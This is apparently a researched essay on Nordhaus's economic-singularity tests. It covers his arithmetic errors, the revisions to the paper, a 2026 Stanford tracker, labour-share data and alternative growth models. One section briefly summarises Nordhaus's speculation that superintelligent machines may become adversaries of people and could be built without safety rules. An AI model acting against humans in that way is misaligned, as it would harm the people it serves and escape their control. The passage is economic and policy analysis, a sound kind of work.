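Nordhaus first looked at who buys information technology. In 2002, American purchases came to $1,217 billion, about 11 percent of GDP, and businesses made 77 percent of them. If an airline uses cheap internet services to run its fleet better, the gain appears in the airline's measured productivity and therefore in the national total. That leaves consumer purchases, about 2.5 percent of GDP, where gains could go unmeasured. Nordhaus supposed that statisticians underestimate productivity growth in these products by 10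 percent a year, which he called "surely an upper bound". He concluded that they would then underestimate total productivity growth by 0.025 percent a year.

The correct answer is 0.25 percent. Both the 2015 and 2017 versions contain the mistake, and in 2017 it is also inconsistent with another figure in the same appendix. Nordhaus considers an error of two percentage points a year in telecommunications and internet access, which made up 2.3 percent of consumer spending. He correctly calculates the effect as 0.05 percent a year, which is twice his supposed maximum for all consumer information technology.

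The 2015 version makes a second error in calculating the value of free time online. Nordhaus assumed that 245 million adults each spend 1.5 hours a day on the internet, a third of it for personal purposes, and that each personal hour is worth $9 more than what it replaced. He arrived at $135 billion a year, or 0.7 percent of GDP, but his assumptions give about $400 billion, or roughly 2 percent. He seems to have divided by three twice. Spread over the twenty years from 1995, the missing growth is about 0.1 percent a year, not 0.04 percent. The 2017 revision omits the calculation.

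These corrections weaken his claim that the first error "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown. An extra 0.25 percentage points would raise measured growth in 2000–14 by a quarter, from 1.0 to 1.25 percent a year. But that is still slightly below the average of 1.3 percent since 1949, so even the largest error he considered doesn't turn the slowdown into an acceleration. Nordhaus also agreed with Robert Gordon that the statistics had missed far larger benefits from older inventions, such as antibiotics and indoor plumbing, than from information technology.

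In 2017 Nordhaus added a test that uses productivity in other industries to detect unmeasured progress in computers. If statisticians underestimate how quickly computers improve, they also underestimate the inputs of an airline that uses them, and the airline's productivity seems to jump for no reason. He compared productivity growth across industries before and after 2000. In computers and electronics, it averaged 7.6 percent a year over 1987–2014 but slowed from 11.0 percent before 2000 to 4.5 percent after. Of the 34 industries in his table, productivity growth sped up in 14 after 2000 and slowed in 20. Some of the 14, such as data processing, use a lot of information technology, while others, such as fishing, do not.

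This is reasonable evidence that businesses weren't having a large hidden boom. It doesn't cover the free apps that consumers use at home, because their value isn't counted in any industry's output. Nordhaus also warned that the method works best where output is easy to measure, as with steel or corn, and less well in health care and finance.

### New tasks and hostile machines

The 2017 revision drops the statement that the paper is not a tract for or against the Singularity and adds a passage, "Old wine in new bottles?", in which Nordhaus replies to the early reader who doubted that machines would make people obsolete.

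Part of that reply concerns a 2016 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their model, machines take over existing tasks while innovation creates more complex ones that people do better than machines. The economy can settle into steady growth with people still at work. Nordhaus accepted this as an account of how work has evolved and objected only that superintelligent machines would break the pattern. His objection therefore doesn't apply to machines short of superintelligence. None of his six tests directly measures how quickly new tasks appear.

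He also rewrote his remarks on danger. Both versions point out that the inventors of new weapons, from the bow to the nuclear bomb, had only a temporary advantage. Whoever builds superintelligence will therefore soon face rivals who have it too, and the machines themselves may become adversaries. In 2015, Nordhaus discussed this under the heading of "evil agents", which included hackers, criminals and hostile states. He added that governments would probably be among the first to use the growing power of computers, and might abuse it. He expected superintelligent machines to develop their own ethics and laws far faster than people had, and wondered whether their sense of justice would resemble ours.

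The 2017 version replaces the speculation about machine ethics with the prospect of an arms race. Nordhaus thought it "super-naïve" to rely on a rule like Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being. One unethical designer could build a superintelligent machine without such a rule, and rival powers would probably then race to build their own.

Nordhaus also looked for signs of the economic singularity in warfare, since armies have strong reasons to replace soldiers with machines. Pay had risen slightly as a share of American defence spending over two decades, so machines weren't yet replacing people on a large scale. He suggested that protecting people from machines would remain a human occupation after the Singularity. This is hard to reconcile with his definition of superintelligence, because a machine that outdoes people in practically every field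 would be better at defence too. People might still refuse to leave the job to machines they don't trust.

### The published article

The article appeared in January 2021, four years after the revision. It has the same six tests, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and the same conclusion that the economic singularity is not near. *Data-Driven Automation*, a 2026 growth-theory paper, confirms that the central assumptions were also the same. It describes a model in which the productivity of capital grows at a rate set outside the model and capital readily replaces labour.

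The opening of the 2021 version, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* reproduces, is more cautious than the 2017 opening. At the end of the 2015 paper, Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative and invited others to rerun the tests, but the 2017 version ended without either remark. In 2021 he again calls the conclusion "tentative" and offers the tests as a source of early warnings. He also notes that the idea had spread to business research, where the consulting firm Accenture was predicting that AI would double economic growth over the next two decades.

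Much of the evidence in the 2021 article was old. In the accompanying archive, Nordhaus's *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the spreadsheets on capital stocks and consumer spending date from June 2014, and those on productivity date from August and September 2019. The results on information capital and the capital-output ratio therefore probably use data that end in 2013 or earlier, before the recent boom in AI.

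The abstracts of the 2015 and 2017 versions both state that the Singularity is not near. The published article's abstract on the journal's website is just the opening paragraph of the introduction, which lists reasons why growth might slow, such as overpopulation and a shortage of great inventions. It mentions neither computers nor the finding, so someone who reads only the abstract could mistake the article for a study of stagnation.

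## How the framing has been used and challenged since

### The tests as a monthly dashboard

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a public dashboard "in the spirit of" Nordhaus's work on the economic singularity. The lab launched it as *The Takeoff Tracker*, later renamed it *The Transformation Tracker*, and updates its twelve indicators every month.

The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six tests from 2021: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a growing share of information capital. It dropped the capital-output ratio, and it also dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It left out unmeasured productivity growth because there are no regular data, but plans to add it later.

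The new indicators include output growth, real interest rates, energy use and electricity generation. Interest rates should rise before explosive growth arrives, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless they earn a high return. Another new indicator is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of capital, counted across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100 percent in electronics, machines would be making machines with no paid human work at any stage.

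To judge an indicator, the lab fits a trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and simulates how it would have varied if the trend had stayed flat from 2010. It then compares the latest one-year average with the simulations. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence.

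| Evidence of transformation | Indicators in the update of 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output; total factor productivity; labour productivity; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry; primary energy use |
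| Contradictory | None |

The lab saw "no decisive evidence" of transformation. Since the launch, only real interest rates had changed, from neutral to mild.

If all twelve indicators had merely fluctuated around their 2010 levels, two or three would probably have come out as mild or strong by chance, and about as many as contradictory. Instead, six came out as mild or strong and none as contradictory, which looks like more than luck, although several of the indicators overlap. But the 2010 baseline also lets an old trend count as evidence. The lab chose it partly for that reason, to give credit for gains that had lasted. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, and they correspond to the two tests that were already positive in 2015.

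### Productivity and labour's share in 2026

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the year to that quarter it grew 2.1 percent, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The two figures imply that growth averaged only about 1.6 percent over the previous three quarters. At 2.1 percent a year, output per hour would take about 33 years to double.

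Labour's share of income looks more dramatic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announced in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* that it had reached a record low in a series that goes back to 1947, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*.

Tariffs may explain some of this. The official measure counts customs duties and other indirect taxes as part of business output, although neither workers nor owners receive the money. Customs revenue had surged, which lowers labour's measured share even if machines have replaced no workers. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken left these taxes out. Labour's share had fallen from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022, but he found no further decline between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. At the pace that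 gives Nordhaus's date of 2100, capital's share would have risen by about 1.5 percentage points in that time. Prakken regards a falling labour share as the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents, so by his own test they had not yet done so. His series ends one quarter before the official record low.

### Buying AI is not the same as replacing workers

Spending on AI has grown far faster than productivity. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) put the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026. The forecast equals about 14 percent of US private fixed investment, up from 3 percent in 2022, though the comparison is rough because the companies' figures are worldwide totals. The official capital stock changes more slowly.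 In the government data that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses, information-processing equipment has only regained the share of business equipment it had in the early 2000s.

When a company fills a building with chips, information capital's share of the capital stock rises as soon as they are installed, even if they never replace any workers. A building boom alone can therefore produce a positive result on one of Nordhaus's tests. His theory also requires that the chips can easily replace labour across the economy.

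Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, distinguish two kinds of replacement. AI companies use AI to write code and develop new models, and firms elsewhere use it in place of their own workers. National figures combine the two and may mostly reflect the few companies that do most of the investing. They also attribute more than 40 percent of the acceleration in total factor productivity since 2017 to software-producing industries, which make up only about 6 percent of the economy outside farming.

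The statistics can also miss replacement that is happening. When a firm rents AI through the cloud, the national accounts may treat the subscription as a running cost instead of a use of capital. Bontadini and colleagues also expect income shares to lag behind the technology, since firms have to reorganise their work before they benefit from AI. A flat labour share in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what the share will be in 2030.

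### Would the data give any warning?

A reader of Nordhaus on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, took this worry much further. The reader objected that a singularity is "almost by definition invisible in present data", because the economy would look strange only after machines had crossed a threshold and begun to improve themselves.

Irving Good had expected something similar in 1959, in a passage quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on the dangers of highly capable AI. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size, so very little time would pass between having no good machines and having a great many excellent ones. AI is now useful enough for five companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, so either today's machines are already near Good's critical size or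 he was wrong that only such machines would be useful.

Nordhaus offered his tests in 2021 as a source of early warnings, but to serve that purpose they have to assume that change is gradual. If the elasticity of substitution is 1.25 and effective capital per worker grows by 15 percent a year, the capital share starts rising at once, by about 0.7 percentage points a year, and growth takes off only decades later. Anyone who reran the tests every few years would see the takeoff coming, but only if the elasticity is already above one and stays there.

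People who expect no warning have to assume that machines will suddenly become able to replace workers. Robin Hanson's 2001 model shows how that could happen. According to Trammell and Korinek, output in the model grows by 4.3 percent a year while robots cost more than workers and by 45 percent a year once robots cost less. Most of Nordhaus's tests would come out negative until the switch.

Even in Hanson's model, machines would keep getting cheaper relative to wages, which would be an early sign. Nordhaus dropped his test for this in 2017, and the Stanford dashboard has no equivalent, but the test should be brought back. Bontadini and colleagues treat the falling quality-adjusted rental price of AI as a leading indicator. Their experimental price index suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years, although their other estimates are more cautious.

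Google DeepMind's researchers expect AI capabilities to improve fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort grow. But those inputs could grow very quickly if AI does the research, so progress might still look abrupt in calendar time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also reports a later estimate by Davidson, in which the median time between AI that can do 20 percent of human cognitive work and AI that can do nearly all of it is only three years. Such a change would probably show up in national accounts while it was under way, but governments would have little time to respond.

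The same paper cites Nordhaus for the view that growth of 20 percent a year is a century or more away. It also cites an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave even odds that AI would make growth about ten times faster by the end of this century, and concludes that explosive growth could plausibly begin in the near future. One can accept Nordhaus's reading of the economic data and still plan for that possibility, because AI research could speed itself up well before total output starts growing faster.

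AI that did its own research could improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips if the returns to software research were above one. These returns are roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In computer chess, the best-measured case in the paper, the estimate is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for other fields are above one, but not by a statistically significant margin.

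### Which stretch of history to extrapolate

In a 2021 thread titled *Are we approaching the singularity?*, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated Nordhaus's paper. The opening post links to the published article but discusses the six supply-side tests from the 2015 version, which include capital costs and wages.

Based only on economic arguments of this kind, one commenter thought the chance of a singularity by 2100 was somewhat under half. Another participant guessed that Nordhaus would say less than 10 percent. The first figure is not reassuring, and the first commenter added that even a singularity a hundred years away would be one of the most important facts about the future.

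The discussion then turned to David Roodman's model of long-run growth. Roodman fitted a curve with random shocks to a single historical series, making few assumptions about what drives growth. Nordhaus used a detailed theory but much less historical data. His productivity series starts in 1890 at the earliest and covers one country, whose growth has been roughly steady for two centuries. Trammell and Korinek's plot of Roodman's data shows growth in world output per person speeding up since 1500. Max Daniel, a participant, saw no reason to trust Nordhaus's method more than Roodman's.

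Roodman's projection has problems of its own. A commenter pointed out that periods of acceleration tend to cluster, so about forty years of relative stagnation should delay any singularity by at least twenty to forty years. Population growth may also have driven the earlier acceleration, and it is unlikely to do so again. This second problem seems more serious, because growth may not accelerate as it did before unless machines take over from people as a source of new ideas.

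### Other routes to a singularity

In Nordhaus's model, a singularity requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, but *Data-Driven Automation* reaches a singularity without it. Either workers or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Doing the task generates data that make machines more productive, so machines take over more tasks. One task may be a poor substitute for another, so capital and labour can look like complements at any moment. An economist measuring the elasticity could then get a figure below one, as Nordhaus did when he allowed for a time trend, even while the economy was heading towards a singularity.

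A simplified version shows why growth gets out of hand. Suppose that output is Y = AK, with the saving rate s and the depreciation rate δ as in Nordhaus's model. If A never falls, then

dY/dt ≥ (s − δ/A)·A·Y.

A now rises with output, in proportion to Y^ω for some ω above zero, instead of growing at a constant rate. Once A is large enough, output therefore grows at least in proportion to Y^(1+ω), so it becomes infinite by a definite date. In an example that isn't in the paper, the saving rate is 20 percent, yearly output starts at half the capital stock and there is no depreciation. Output then becomes infinite after 90 years if ω is 0.1 and after 10 years if ω is 0.5.

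*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that infinite output is physically impossible, though a strong acceleration is not. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) criticises Nordhaus's 2015 version for not distinguishing singularities that arrive by a definite date from those that are approached but never reached.

Trammell and Korinek survey many more possibilities. The first three rows below come from their survey, and the last describes the data-driven model.

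| Main assumption | Growth | Labour's share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information capital readily replaces labour and keeps improving, as in Nordhaus's model | Rises without limit but stays finite at every date | Falls to zero | Rise faster and faster |
| Robots become perfect substitutes for workers once they are cheap enough, and land is limited | Jumps to a higher steady rate | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |
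| Machines take over one task after another but never all, and tasks are hard to substitute | Reaches a higher steady rate | Settles above zero | Grow faster |
| Production generates data that improve machines | Becomes infinite by a definite date | Falls to zero | Stagnate in the long run |

Wages behave differently in almost every row, so Nordhaus was probably right to drop wage growth from his list in 2017. The capital share is a better indicator, but it can miss the third case, in which growth speeds up and workers keep a stable share of income.

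### Asking what companies expect

Wachter and Wachter avoid the delay in the statistics by inferring companies' beliefs from how much they spend. In their model, the capital a firm wants is proportional to its productivity. They estimate that the five technology companies had $620 billion of AI capital before the boom and put the companies' spending over 2024–27 at $2,452 billion. After allowing for depreciation, spending on that scale breaks even only if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold.

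The model then allows for up to two more jumps of the same size by 2030, with a 25 percent chance of none, 50 percent of one and 25 percent of two. The extra growth in GDP by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives about 40 for the highest case. Wachter and Wachter use "singularity" to mean the case with two more jumps, not growth that accelerates for ever. Spread over four years, 58 points is about 12 percent a year on top of ordinary growth, still below Nordhaus's 20 percent.

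The method depends entirely on the companies' judgement. Three quarters of the spending is projected for 2026 and 2027, and none of the five companies has issued formal guidance for 2027. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, as managers were in the late 1990s when they laid too much fibre-optic cable. Each company may also be spending to win a market that they can't all win. The method also can't show whether AI is replacing labour, because the model fixes capital's share in each sector at one third.

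Their results also cast doubt on using interest rates as an early sign of a boom. In the model, expected long-run growth is about 7 percent a year, but it is so uncertain that people still want safe assets. The safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. The bond yields on the Stanford dashboard could therefore stay close to normal even if investors expected a boom.
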